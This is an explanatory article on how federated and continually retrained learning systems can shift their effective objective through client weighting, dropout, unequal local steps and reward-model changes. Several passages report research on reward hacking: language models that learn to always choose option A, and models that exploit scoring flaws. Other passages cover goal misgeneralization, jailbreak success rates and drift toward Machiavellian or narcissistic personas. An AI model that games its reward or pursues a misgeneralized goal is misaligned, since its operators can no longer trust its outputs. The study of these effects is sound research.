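# Accountability and changes of objective in federated and continually retrained learning systems

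## Background: federated learning and automatic retraining

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and cannot or will not pool. Each party, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, which combines them into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method and proposed it for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), and hospitals, banks and drug companies have since adopted it. Continual retraining is a separate practice that can be combined with federated learning. The operators of a model already in use keep updating it, whether on a schedule, after an alarm or from its users' reactions.

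### Loss, gradient steps and reward

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the model is. *Federated Learning* (Jung, 2026) explains this with weather records from Finland, where the model predicts a day's highest temperature at a given station. A common choice of loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the measured temperature. If the temperature reached −20 degrees, a forecast of −17 has a loss of 9, and a forecast of −10 has a loss of 100. Training aims to make the average loss over all recorded days as small as possible. People choose the loss, and their choice affects how much large errors count relative to small ones. Under squared error, one miss of ten degrees counts as much as a hundred misses of one degree, whereas under the absolute difference it counts as much as ten.

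A model of this sort is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Let x stand for all of them together and F(x) for the average loss they produce. The gradient ∇F(x) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the training program moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

x ← x − η∇F(x)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The program repeats this step many times, usually estimating the gradient from a small batch of examples. The procedure does not take into account whether the forecasts are useful to anyone, so the loss in the code can differ from what the operators say the system is for, from what the whole training process ends up minimising, and from what the finished model tends to do.

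For some tasks, there is no correct answer, such as a thermometer reading, to compare the program's output with. In reinforcement learning, the program tries out actions, receives a score called the reward for each, and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The reward plays the same part as the loss, except that training raises it instead of lowering it.

### One round of federated averaging

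Suppose that three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 patient records. Each hospital i has its own average loss Fᵢ(x), and federated training sets out to minimise the weighted sum

F(x) = Σᵢ pᵢFᵢ(x), with pᵢ = nᵢ/n

where nᵢ is the number of records at hospital i and n is the total. The weights pᵢ are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With these weights F(x) equals the average loss over all 10,000 records, exactly as if they lay in one database and each counted once.

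McMahan and colleagues proposed to minimise this sum by federated averaging. The method and its variants are still among the most popular in practice, according to Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, a review of Google's experience. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a round of training into five steps:

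1. The coordinator selects clients for the round. Phones may qualify only while they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data, taking a number of gradient steps.
4. The coordinator collects the results and combines them. It may drop clients that are slow to answer, and under secure aggregation, a protocol that hides single updates, it sees only their sum.
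5. The coordinator updates the shared model, and the next round begins.

In federated averaging, step 4 takes a weighted average of each parameter. If the three hospitals return the values 2, 4 and 10 for some parameter, the new shared value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.4. A rule that weighted the hospitals equally would also be easy to write and defend, but it would give about 5.3 and therefore a different model.

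The averaging is clearly justified in the special case where every client takes part and takes exactly one gradient step on all its data. The weighted average of the returned models is then the model that one step on the pooled data would have produced. McMahan and colleagues let clients take many steps before reporting back, because on phones communication is a much tighter constraint than computation, and they needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds as a result. But with many steps the average no longer exactly matches pooled training, and for neural networks averaging can fail outright.

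They showed this with two networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. When the two networks started from different random parameters, averaging their parameters produced a network that performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the averaged network had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging resembles the second case because it gives every client the same starting model in each round. The resemblance is only partial, since both sets of images were random samples of the same collection, whereas the patients of two hospitals are not random samples of the same population.

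### Federations of institutions and federations of devices

Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. A "cross-silo" federation typically joins 2 to 100 organisations, which are almost always reachable. The coordinator can identify and address each one, and each can take part in every round. A "cross-device" federation may draw on a million to ten billion phones or other devices, of which perhaps 50 to 5,000 train in a given round. Each device will probably take part only once in a training task, the coordinator has no identifier with which to contact it again, and 5 percent or more of the devices selected drop out before they finish. This difference matters for accountability because a coordinator can call a hospital whose updates look odd but cannot trace an odd update back to a phone after the round ends.

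The Cancer AI Alliance is a current federation of institutions. TechTarget reported that four American cancer centres (Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins) opened its platform in October 2025, with Fred Hutch coordinating. Dana-Farber says the platform draws on data from more than a million patients. By March 2026 the centres were testing it in eight pilot projects. Fred Hutch (2026) describes one of them, a model to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would benefit most from early radiation. Clemens Grassberger, who leads the work, chooses a model structure using Fred Hutch's data and then sends the model to the other centres. Each centre trains it on roughly 70 percent of its de-identified records and returns the weights, which a central server merges. The merged model goes back to the centres for further training and finally for testing on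 the remaining 30 percent of records. The project is still research and some way from clinical use. Grassberger hoped to have a running model within months, but he also told Fred Hutch that he had seen many approaches fail in the past 15 years.

Commercial federations also exist. Apheris, which runs them for drug makers, had AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda jointly fine-tune OpenFold3, a model that predicts molecular structures. The training took under ten weeks, according to Apheris' *Federated Learning*. Apheris' *FEDERATED NETWORK* states that the data included more than 20,000 private structures and that the participating members own the resulting weights. It also reports that the model became significantly better at the surfaces where two proteins meet, although nobody had optimised for that. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research*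 (2026) now counts nine drug companies in Apheris' structural-biology network.

Most public information about such projects comes from the parties themselves. Researchers have studied cross-silo federations less than cross-device ones. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) is, to its authors' knowledge, the first study to interview the people who run cross-silo federations.

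Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented federation of devices, and its design has recently changed. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the old system with the new. Under the old system, phones computed the updates themselves. During 38 days of training for a Japanese language model, Google's servers saw 35.5 million available devices, of which only 8.5 million, or 24 percent, contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but were never able to complete it. Devices were more likely to be selected if they were often available, or were available when few others were. The loss that the training minimised therefore included no data from about three quarters of the available devices. McMahan and colleagues warned in 2016 that a device's availability is correlated with the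 data it holds, since speakers of American and British English, for instance, are likely to plug in their phones at different times.

In the new system, phones upload encrypted training data. The training runs on special server hardware that decrypts the data only for programs Google has listed in a public log. For the Japanese model, Google gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. It also tested an English model from the new system on live groups of 3.5 million devices each and found typing speed unchanged. These are Google's own measurements, though outsiders can inspect the published programs.

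Whether the new Gboard system still counts as federated learning depends on the definition. Avent and colleagues required each client's raw data to stay where it is, and the system breaks that condition. The 2024 review by Daly and colleagues proposed a definition under which clients need only keep control of their data, which programs may use it and how those programs anonymise it. The older definition, under which data stays local and clients send only model updates, remains the common one and appears in the European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025).

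### Retraining after release

A model reflects data from the period when it was trained, but conditions later change. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) distinguish two forms of this drift in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the correct answer stays the same. For example, a cancer centre begins to admit older patients, but a given scan still indicates the same risk of fracture. In concept drift, the relation itself changes. If a new drug strengthens patients' bones, the same scan now indicates a lower risk.

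Covariate shift is easier to detect than concept drift. It often shows up in the inputs alone, so a monitoring program can compare this month's patients with last year's. To detect concept drift, which invalidates what the model has learned, the operator usually needs new outcome data, in this case whether patients went on to have a fracture, and these data are slow and expensive to collect.

Operators retrain in three main ways:

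- On a schedule. A bank refits its fraud detector on the first of every month with the latest transactions.
- When drift sets off an alarm. A hospital's monitoring program finds that incoming records differ from the training data by more than a set threshold and starts a new training run.
- From live feedback. A keyboard treats every suggestion that a user accepts as a correct answer and learns from it.

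Afdideh and colleagues add two more triggers for retraining: a manual decision and a change upstream in the data supply. The operator must also decide how much old data to keep. Retraining on the full collection guards against "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses earlier abilities as it acquires new ones. Training on a moving window of recent data, or on each new example as it arrives, keeps the model more current but increases the risk of forgetting.

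When retraining follows a schedule or an alarm, somebody has chosen the date or the threshold, perhaps years before the alarm trips. Live feedback involves no such decision about each update, because the model changes a little with every reaction. The reactions are also only a proxy for what the operator wants to know. McMahan and colleagues suggested, for example, that a phone could infer the labels for a photo model from which pictures its owner deletes, shares or views. That saves a great deal of labelling, but people don't necessarily value the pictures they view often. The European Union's paper calls continuous training on operating data "automatic evolution" and concludes that validation and testing must then be continuous too.

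Human reactions enter the training of large language models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Usually, people compare two or more of the model's answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, commonly with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. By the time of Daly and colleagues' 2024 review, post-training that combines this technique with training on example answers had become standard for large models. The reward estimates what certain people preferred at a certain time. If the developers recruit other raters, give raters new instructions or begin to collect ratings from users of the released product, the reward can change even though the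 training code stays the same.

Federated learning makes such shifts harder to observe. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, warns medical researchers that it can introduce unexpected imbalances in a model's accuracy. Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning*, find that work on human oversight has concentrated on the clients, because the server, which combines the updates, is close to a black box. For networks with no central server, Avent and colleagues asked who decides which model to train and who has to debug it when something goes wrong. A coordinator is part of the answer because it chose the aggregation rule, but it did not choose which phones were plugged in, which new patients the hospitals saw or which suggestions people accepted. Each of these can alter what the training optimises.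 It can therefore be unclear who noticed a change of objective, who decided on it and who can show that it was right.

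## What counts as a change of objective

People who disagree about whether a system's objective has changed often mean different things by "objective". Four meanings need separate names:

- The stated objective is what the operators say the system should achieve.
- The coded objective is the loss or reward in the training program.
- The effective objective is the function that the whole training process in fact optimises, given its data, weights, participants and filters.
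- The learned behaviour is what the trained model actually tends to do. No objective fully determines it.

Each of the four can change while the others stay the same. Suppose the three hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records jointly train a model to predict which patients with cancer in their bones will have a fracture. If the hospitals announce that the model will ration scarce radiotherapy places instead of warning doctors, and nobody retrains it, only the stated objective has changed. If an engineer doubles the loss and halves the learning rate, the code changes but every gradient step stays the same. If the smallest hospital leaves, the function that training minimises changes at once, but doctors keep using the old model until the next update. If the hospitals retrain from different random starting parameters, they may get a model with the same average loss that relies more on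 a patient's age and less on the scan.

### Ranking the candidate models

Two effective objectives should count as the same if they rank all candidate models alike, where the candidates are all the settings that the parameters could take. This criterion is better than comparing numerical values, because the doubled loss differs in value from the original for almost every model but ranks the models in the same order.

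Research on reinforcement learning already uses this criterion for rewards. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, count two reward functions as equivalent if they put all policies in the same order, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. They point out that ordinary distance misleads in both directions. A reward and a thousand times that reward lie far apart and order policies identically, while a very small reward and its negative lie close together and order them in reverse. Three kinds of alteration, alone or combined, leave the order intact, and no others do:

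- multiplying the reward by a positive constant;
- shifting reward among the possible outcomes of an action so that its expected reward stays the same;
- "potential shaping", which replaces R(s, a, s′) by R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here an action a leads from state s to state s′, Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. Since that term doesn't depend on the policy, every policy's total shifts by the same amount.

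Under a weaker criterion, the objective stays the same as long as the best policies do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes this from the stricter criterion that the ordering of all policies stays the same. Two rewards with the same ordering always share their best policies, but two rewards can also share their best policies while ordering the rest differently. The stricter criterion suits real training better because training a large neural network rarely produces the best possible model, so the order among imperfect models affects which one the operators get.

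### Five cases

Two candidate models will serve for several of the cases. The table gives their average losses at each hospital, where lower is better.

| | Hospital 1 (6,000 records) | Hospital 2 (3,000) | Hospital 3 (1,000) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.300 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.276 |

With all three hospitals, model B is better. If hospital 3 leaves, the averages become 0.233 for A and 0.273 for B, and the order reverses. A client's departure can therefore change the effective objective without any change to the code. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Flexible Device Participation in Federated Learning*, call this an "objective shift". They regard it as unavoidable when a client joins but optional when one leaves, because the coordinator can keep the departed client in the objective without further updates from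 it. They recommend whichever choice gives the smaller training loss, which usually means dropping the client if enough training time remains. Whether hospital 3's patients will still depend on the model seems at least as relevant to that choice as the training loss.

*Communication-Efficient Federated Learning under Dynamic Device Arrival and Departure* (Chang, Han and colleagues, 2024) divides training into sessions and gives each session its own objective, the average loss over the devices available in that session. A device that belongs to the session but misses a round doesn't change that objective. This is reasonable if absences are random. But if the same kind of device is always absent, as may have happened with the three quarters of available Gboard devices that never contributed, its data are formally part of the objective but don't influence the result.

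It is harder to decide whether newer patient data change the objective. Suppose that hospital 1 replaces its records from 2020 with records from 2026. The average loss now covers different people, so its values change and some nearly tied models switch rank. Strictly, the effective objective has changed. One could instead define it as the expected loss over the population from which the records come. A fresh sample of similar patients would then leave the objective unchanged, but a new drug that strengthened bones would change it. This definition requires someone to specify the population. The new records change the objective if the hospitals meant "our patients in 2020", but if they meant "our current patients", retraining serves the same intention as before, and the model would become outdated without it.

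Moving a decision threshold has the opposite result. Suppose the model estimates each patient's risk of fracture, doctors offer radiation above 0.5, and the hospitals then lower that threshold to 0.2. The training and its ranking of models stay the same, so by the criterion the effective objective is unchanged. Yet if the risk estimates are accurate, a threshold of 0.5 makes sense when a missed fracture is as bad as a needless treatment, and 0.2 makes sense when it is four times as bad. The hospitals have changed how they weigh harms to patients. The criterion does not detect this because it compares only models, but treatment depends on both the model and the threshold. An operator who relies on the criterion should log threshold changes separately.

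When developers retrain a reward model on new labels, the effective objective changes unless the new model ranks all answers in the same order as the old one. An identical ranking is unlikely because reward models pick up peculiarities of their labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models favoured structured answers 89.5 percent of the time and wordy ones 60.1 percent, and links such biases to patterns in the training data.

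Reward models trained on identical labels can still assign different rewards. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that the choice of base model affects the scores. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma ranked variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama ranked variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, a difference of medium size. The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical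 data and settings. Their main test used single-word answers, so the size of the effect on long answers is less certain. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that reward models score text from their own base model slightly higher, even after separating the models by their training data. A developer who upgrades the base model can therefore change the objective without changing the code or the labels.

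The last case is a security filter that discards any update too far from the others. If hospital 3's patients differ from the rest, the filter may discard its updates in every round. Training then favours model A, as if hospital 3 had left, but the hospital is still listed as a member and may not know that its updates are being discarded. If an attacker controls hospital 3's server, discarding its updates protects the other hospitals but also removes its genuine patients from the average. The filter changes the effective objective in both situations, but there is an obvious reason to welcome the change only when there is an attacker.

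### "The code did not change"

An operator could dispute several of these verdicts with a short argument:

1. The objective is the loss in the code.
2. The code did not change.
3. Therefore the objective did not change.

The objective depends on the records and their weights as well as on the loss in the code, so it can change when new records arrive or a hospital leaves, even though the code stays the same. The code contains a function f(x, d), the error of a model with parameters x on a record d. This function alone doesn't rank models A and B, because A does better on some records and B on others. The program can rank them only by averaging f over particular records with particular weights. In the example, removing hospital 3 changes which model is better, although f stays the same.

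In reinforcement learning, the code determines even less of what a system learns to do. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) describes the specification of such a system as its rewards, actions, observations and states together. The policy that a reward favours also depends on the consequences of actions. If a video app's users begin to react differently to its suggestions, the same reward for viewing time can favour a different policy.

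The operator can still define "objective" as the loss in the code. This definition is useful because engineers can inspect code, date each edit and find out who made it. But under it, "the objective did not change" would not assure hospital 3's patients that training still takes any account of them.

### A threshold of materiality

The opposite complaint is that the ranking criterion is far too broad. A neural network has an immense number of possible settings, and adding one patient record will probably reverse the order of some pair that was almost tied. If every change of data counts as a change of objective, then so does every retraining, and a warning issued each time would be useless.

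This is a good objection to using the strict criterion as an alarm, but a weaker one to the definition, because one can also measure how far a ranking has moved and act only when the change exceeds a materiality threshold. Skalse and colleagues provide such a measure for rewards. They remove the differences that cannot affect the order of policies, rescale both rewards to a standard size and take the distance between the results. In the version that *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses, the distance is 0 exactly when the orders agree and 1 exactly when they are opposite. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, which is the most one can lose by one reward's standard while improving the other. A small distance therefore guarantees that the possible loss is small. The proofs assume finitely many states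 and actions.

For a client that leaves a federation, Ruan and colleagues derive a limit on how far the best model can move:

‖w* − w̃*‖ ≤ (2√(2L)/μ) × (nₗ/n) × √Γₗ

The best parameters before and after the departure are w* and w̃*, and nₗ/n is the departing client's share of the records. Γₗ is the extra loss on that client's data from using the new shared model instead of the client's own best model, and L and μ describe the curvature of the loss. Other things equal, losing hospital 2, which holds 30 percent of the records, could move the best model three times as far as losing hospital 3, which holds 10 percent. The proof holds only for bowl-shaped losses, which neural networks don't have. It also gives only an upper limit, so it can show that a change is small but not that it is large.

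An operator can train under the new conditions and test the result under the old objective. After hospital 3 leaves, training selects model A, which raises the loss under the old objective from 0.276 to 0.300, or about 9 percent. A 10 percent threshold would allow this change, even though the loss for hospital 3's patients triples from 0.30 to 0.90. The operator therefore needs thresholds for single clients and for groups of patients as well as for the overall average.

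A test for a change of objective should compare each update with a reference version, a fixed earlier model, as well as with its immediate predecessor. Twelve monthly updates that each raise the loss by 1 percent raise it by nearly 13 percent over the year, yet none would exceed a limit of 2 percent per update.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, describes this kind of accumulation in AI agents that modify themselves, and offers some evidence that it can be hard to undo. He rewrote an agent's description of itself to make it more decisive, let it build up memories under the new description, and then restored the old one. A second model scored how decisive the agent was. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 and fell only to 5.4 after the old description was restored, so about two thirds of the shift remained. The experiment covered five tasks and one family of models, and it changed the agent's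 memories but not its parameters, so it is at most weak evidence about retraining.

Choosing the threshold still requires a judgement about which losses matter and to whom, and the law sets its own tests for some products. The definition of a change of objective is therefore imprecise in borderline cases, but operators can at least set the threshold before they know which updates will cross it.

### Six training objectives compared

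In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested how much the coded objective affects the finished model. They fine-tuned language models under six objectives, keeping the tasks, model structure and optimisation settings the same. The tasks were school arithmetic, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice, and the training budgets ran up to 800,000 tokens (fragments of text). They then measured accuracy, the success rate of five jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests) and persona drift. They measured persona drift by asking questions that reveal Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic traits and recording how often the answers matched the trait.

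The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The success rates are averages over all attacks and training budgets, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The last column refers mainly to arithmetic training.

| Objective | What the training does | Attack success after arithmetic training (%) | Attack success after legal training (%) | Persona drift at large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Makes the reference answers more probable | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | Strongest |
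| Direct preference optimisation | Widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | Clear |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Ties behaviour to a control marker in the prompt | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | Reduced |
| Inoculation prompting | Explicitly requests bad behaviour in half the prompts | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | Close to supervised |
| Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) | Combines supervised and preference training | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | None significant |
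| KL regularisation | Penalises departure from a reference model | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | None significant |

Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the training objectives hardly differed in vulnerability to attack at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, but diverged sharply from about 200,000 tokens, with supervised and direct preference training becoming the most vulnerable. After training on 800,000 tokens of arithmetic, inoculation prompting reached 73.5 percent accuracy with 9.3 percent attack success, while ORPO reached 60.0 percent accuracy with 8.7 percent attack success.

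The averages fit this account poorly. Supervised training has the second-lowest attack success on arithmetic, and KL regularisation, which supposedly limits vulnerability, has the highest. If the objectives gave similar results at small budgets, averaging over budgets can hide a late divergence, but it doesn't easily explain that reversal. After legal training, all six objectives are within half a point of one another, well within the margin of error.

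The training data also varied along with the objective. Direct preference optimisation and ORPO both used unsafe answers as examples to reject, and the other methods did not, so some of ORPO's robustness may come from the extra data. But direct preference optimisation gained much less robustness than ORPO from the same kind of data, which suggests that the form of the loss also contributed.

The result on persona drift is more informative. The operators wanted better answers on a benign task throughout, and the arithmetic data had nothing to do with narcissism. The models still drifted under some objectives but not others, a difference that appeared only after long training and that a test of task accuracy would not have revealed. All the models were of modest size and the training adjusted only small added sets of parameters, so the amount of drift may be different in the largest systems.

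### One reward, several possible goals

A model can also acquire the wrong goal from a reward that is correct on every training example. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) named this problem. It occurs when a trained agent still acts capably in a changed environment, but as if it were optimising a different reward. In the standard example, an agent learns to collect a coin that always lies at the end of the level. When the researchers move the coin, the agent runs to the end anyway. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extended the definition from reinforcement learning to any training method. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found similar behaviour in a simulated mouse that learned to head for the corner where the cheese usually lay.

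Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced the effect in language models. They turned 1,266 school arithmetic problems into multiple-choice questions and always made option A the correct one. They rewarded only correct answers, but a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, chose A 99 percent of the time and scored 26 percent, about what guessing would give. A copy trained on shuffled options scored 67 percent. Qwen2.5-3B often worked out the right number but still chose A. A judging model put this at about 66 percent of cases, while a stricter numerical check found only 19 percent.

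Larger Qwen2.5 models trained with the same reward on the same questions mostly continued to solve the problems. "Solve the problem" and "always choose A" tie for first place under the ranking criterion on the training data, so the effective objective does not determine which one a model learns. That depends on the model and partly on chance, since runs with different random seeds also produced different results. Later training on shuffled options repaired the damage unevenly. Two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84 percent of the time on a separate set of 50 general-knowledge questions. That set is small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

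The wording of training prompts can also matter. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models in an environment where they could earn reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Models that learned to do this behaved worse on separate misalignment tests. Inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions but not the reward, reduced the effect. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiment, the same technique did little against persona drift, so its benefit may depend on what the training teaches.

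When operators retrain a system repeatedly, the order of training may affect its final behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Most agents learned to pursue one object and then, in a second stage, another. Brown and Young then offered them pairs of objects in 276 new settings. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing, a simple score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded, and reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably. These are toy agents, and language models may behave differently. But if the pattern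 holds more widely, two models with the same current objective can behave differently because of what earlier versions learned, and an auditor would need the training history as well as the latest objective to predict what either will do.

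## How distributed training changes the objective

A federation can minimise a different function from the one it declared because some clients do more work per round than others. This can happen even if every member stays, nobody edits the code and the coordinator accepts every update. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved this for federated averaging in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* and called the effect "objective inconsistency". If client i has the declared weight pᵢ and takes τᵢ gradient steps on its own data in each round, training minimises a sum in which that client's loss has a weight proportional to pᵢτᵢ.

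### Unequal numbers of local steps

The derivation is short for a model with a single parameter x. Let client i have the loss

Fᵢ(x) = (x − eᵢ)²/2

so that eᵢ is the value that best fits the client's own data. The gradient is x − eᵢ.

1. One local step replaces x by x − η(x − eᵢ), which multiplies the distance to eᵢ by 1 − η.
2. After τᵢ steps, the remaining distance is (1 − η)^τᵢ times the original one. The client has therefore moved by Kᵢ(eᵢ − x), where Kᵢ = 1 − (1 − η)^τᵢ.
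3. The coordinator averages these movements with the declared weights, so the shared parameter moves by Σᵢ pᵢKᵢ(eᵢ − x).
4. Training settles where this movement is zero, at x̃ = Σᵢ pᵢKᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢKᵢ.
5. For a small learning rate, Kᵢ is close to ητᵢ. The η cancels, which leaves x̃ = Σᵢ pᵢτᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢτᵢ.

This value minimises Σᵢ pᵢτᵢFᵢ(x), whereas the declared objective is Σᵢ pᵢFᵢ(x).

In a simple example, three hospitals have equal declared weights and best values of 0, 0 and 12. The declared objective is smallest at their mean, 4. Hospitals 1 and 2 take ten steps per round, but hospital 3 has a slow computer and takes only one. Training then settles at 12/21, or about 0.57, and further rounds don't bring it closer to 4. Hospital 3's declared weight is one third, but its effective weight is one twenty-first. Its loss is about 65, compared with 32 at the declared optimum, and the average loss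 across the three hospitals is about 22 instead of 16.

Slow hardware can make clients take different numbers of steps when each round has a time limit. A more common cause is the usual instruction that every client make the same number of passes through its data. In the federation with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, one pass in batches of 100 takes 60, 30 and 10 steps. The number of records then counts twice, once in the declared weight and once in the number of steps, so the effective weights are about 78, 20 and 2 percent instead of 60, 30 and 10. With these weights, model A from the earlier table has an average loss of 0.235 and model B has 0.265. Training therefore favours model A, as it would if hospital 3 had left, even though model B is better under the declared weights.

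Optimiser settings can have the same effect as extra steps. Momentum, for example, adds part of the previous steps to each new one. By Wang and colleagues' formula, a client that takes ten steps with a momentum of 0.9 counts about as much as one that takes 41 steps without it. A hospital engineer who switches momentum on to speed up local training could roughly quadruple the hospital's weight in the shared model.

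Wang and colleagues show that the result extends beyond parabolas. For any smooth losses, under standard assumptions about noise, training converges to a stationary point of the reweighted sum, a point where the sum's gradient is zero. They find only two cases with no inconsistency. In the first, all clients accumulate the same amount of local progress. In the second, all clients have identical losses, so the weights make no difference.

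### Normalised averaging

Wang and colleagues' remedy, FedNova, divides each client's movement by its number of steps before averaging, then scales up the average so that training doesn't slow down. Suppose the three hospitals start at 4, the declared optimum. Hospitals 1 and 2 each move by about −40η and hospital 3 by 8η. Federated averaging combines these into −24η, which pulls the model away from 4. After division by the number of steps, the movements are −4η, −4η and 8η, which sum to zero, so the model stays at 4.

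The correction is exact only in the limit of small learning rates, as the formula in step 4 shows when one puts in actual numbers:

| Learning rate η | Federated averaging settles at | FedNova settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 5.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 4.12 |
| Close to 0 | 0.57 | 4.00 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, FedNova overshoots. At hospitals 1 and 2, each of the ten steps starts closer to the hospital's own best value than the one before, so the steps get shorter and their average is shorter than hospital 3's single step. The convergence proof therefore uses a smaller learning rate the longer the training runs. It also assumes that the clients' gradients don't differ too much and that either all clients take part or the coordinator samples them randomly without bias.

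FedNova also depends on correct step counts. A client can divide its update by its number of steps before reporting it, so the coordinator doesn't need to know how the client trained. But if a client takes ten steps and divides by one, its update will count ten times as much as it should.

In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, Wang and colleagues split the data unevenly among 16 clients, each of which took between 16 and 408 steps per round. After 100 rounds, FedNova classified 66.3 percent of the test images correctly and federated averaging 60.7 percent. With momentum, the figures were 73.3 and 65.3 percent. In a second test, each client's number of steps also varied at random from round to round, up to 1,020, and FedNova reached 73.2 percent and federated averaging 64.2 percent. When they added a technique that corrects for differences between clients'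 gradients, both methods reached 74.7 percent. Test accuracy is thus an unreliable sign of whether a federation is optimising its declared objective.

### Dropout and failed uploads

Clients also lose influence when their updates fail to arrive. *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) analyses this together with unequal steps. In the paper's model, the coordinator divides the sum of the updates by the number of clients it sampled, so a lost update counts as an update of zero. If client i's upload fails with probability qᵢ, its effective weight is therefore proportional to pᵢ(1 − qᵢ)τᵢ.

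The table applies this formula to the three hospitals, again for small learning rates. The last column shows what happens if the coordinator corrects for the number of steps but ignores the failures.

| Steps per round | Failed uploads | Plain averaging | Corrected for steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0%, 0%, 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 10, 10, 1 | 0%, 0%, 50% | 0.29 | 2.4 |
| 10, 10, 5 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 4.0 | 6.0 |

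In the last row, the two biases cancel because hospitals 1 and 2 do twice as much work as hospital 3, but half of their work never reaches the coordinator. If the coordinator then adopts FedNova, believing this removes a distortion, the result moves from 4 to 6.

In Weng and colleagues' method, FedACS, the coordinator selects client i with a probability proportional to pᵢ/((1 − qᵢ)τᵢ), so it selects clients with few steps or poor connections more often. In the second row of the table, it would select hospital 3 in about 91 percent of draws and each of the others in about 4.5 percent. This restores the declared optimum of 4, but the shared model moves on average only about a fifth as far per round as it did under plain averaging.

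To make this correction, the coordinator needs each client's failure rate and step count, updated every round if they vary. Without any correction, if the rates vary, each round optimizes a slightly different objective, and Weng and colleagues' guarantee that training converges no longer holds. The method also cannot help a client whose updates never arrive, since no selection rate makes up for a failure rate of 100 percent. Reweighting the other updates also could not have brought in the data of the Gboard devices that never received any work.

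The theory assumes that failures occur independently at random. If a hospital trains on each day's new records and its connection tends to fail on the days when it admits the most emergency patients, FedACS will restore the hospital's total weight but still underrepresent those patients.

Weng and colleagues tested FedACS on three image-recognition tasks with 20 clients and report accuracy gains of 4.3 to 36 percent over six other methods. On CIFAR-10, FedACS reached 40 percent accuracy in 100 rounds and federated averaging took 143, but a rival selection method that ignores both failures and step counts took only 80. A federation that picks its method by training speed might therefore choose one that optimises the wrong sum.

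### Clients that steer the model

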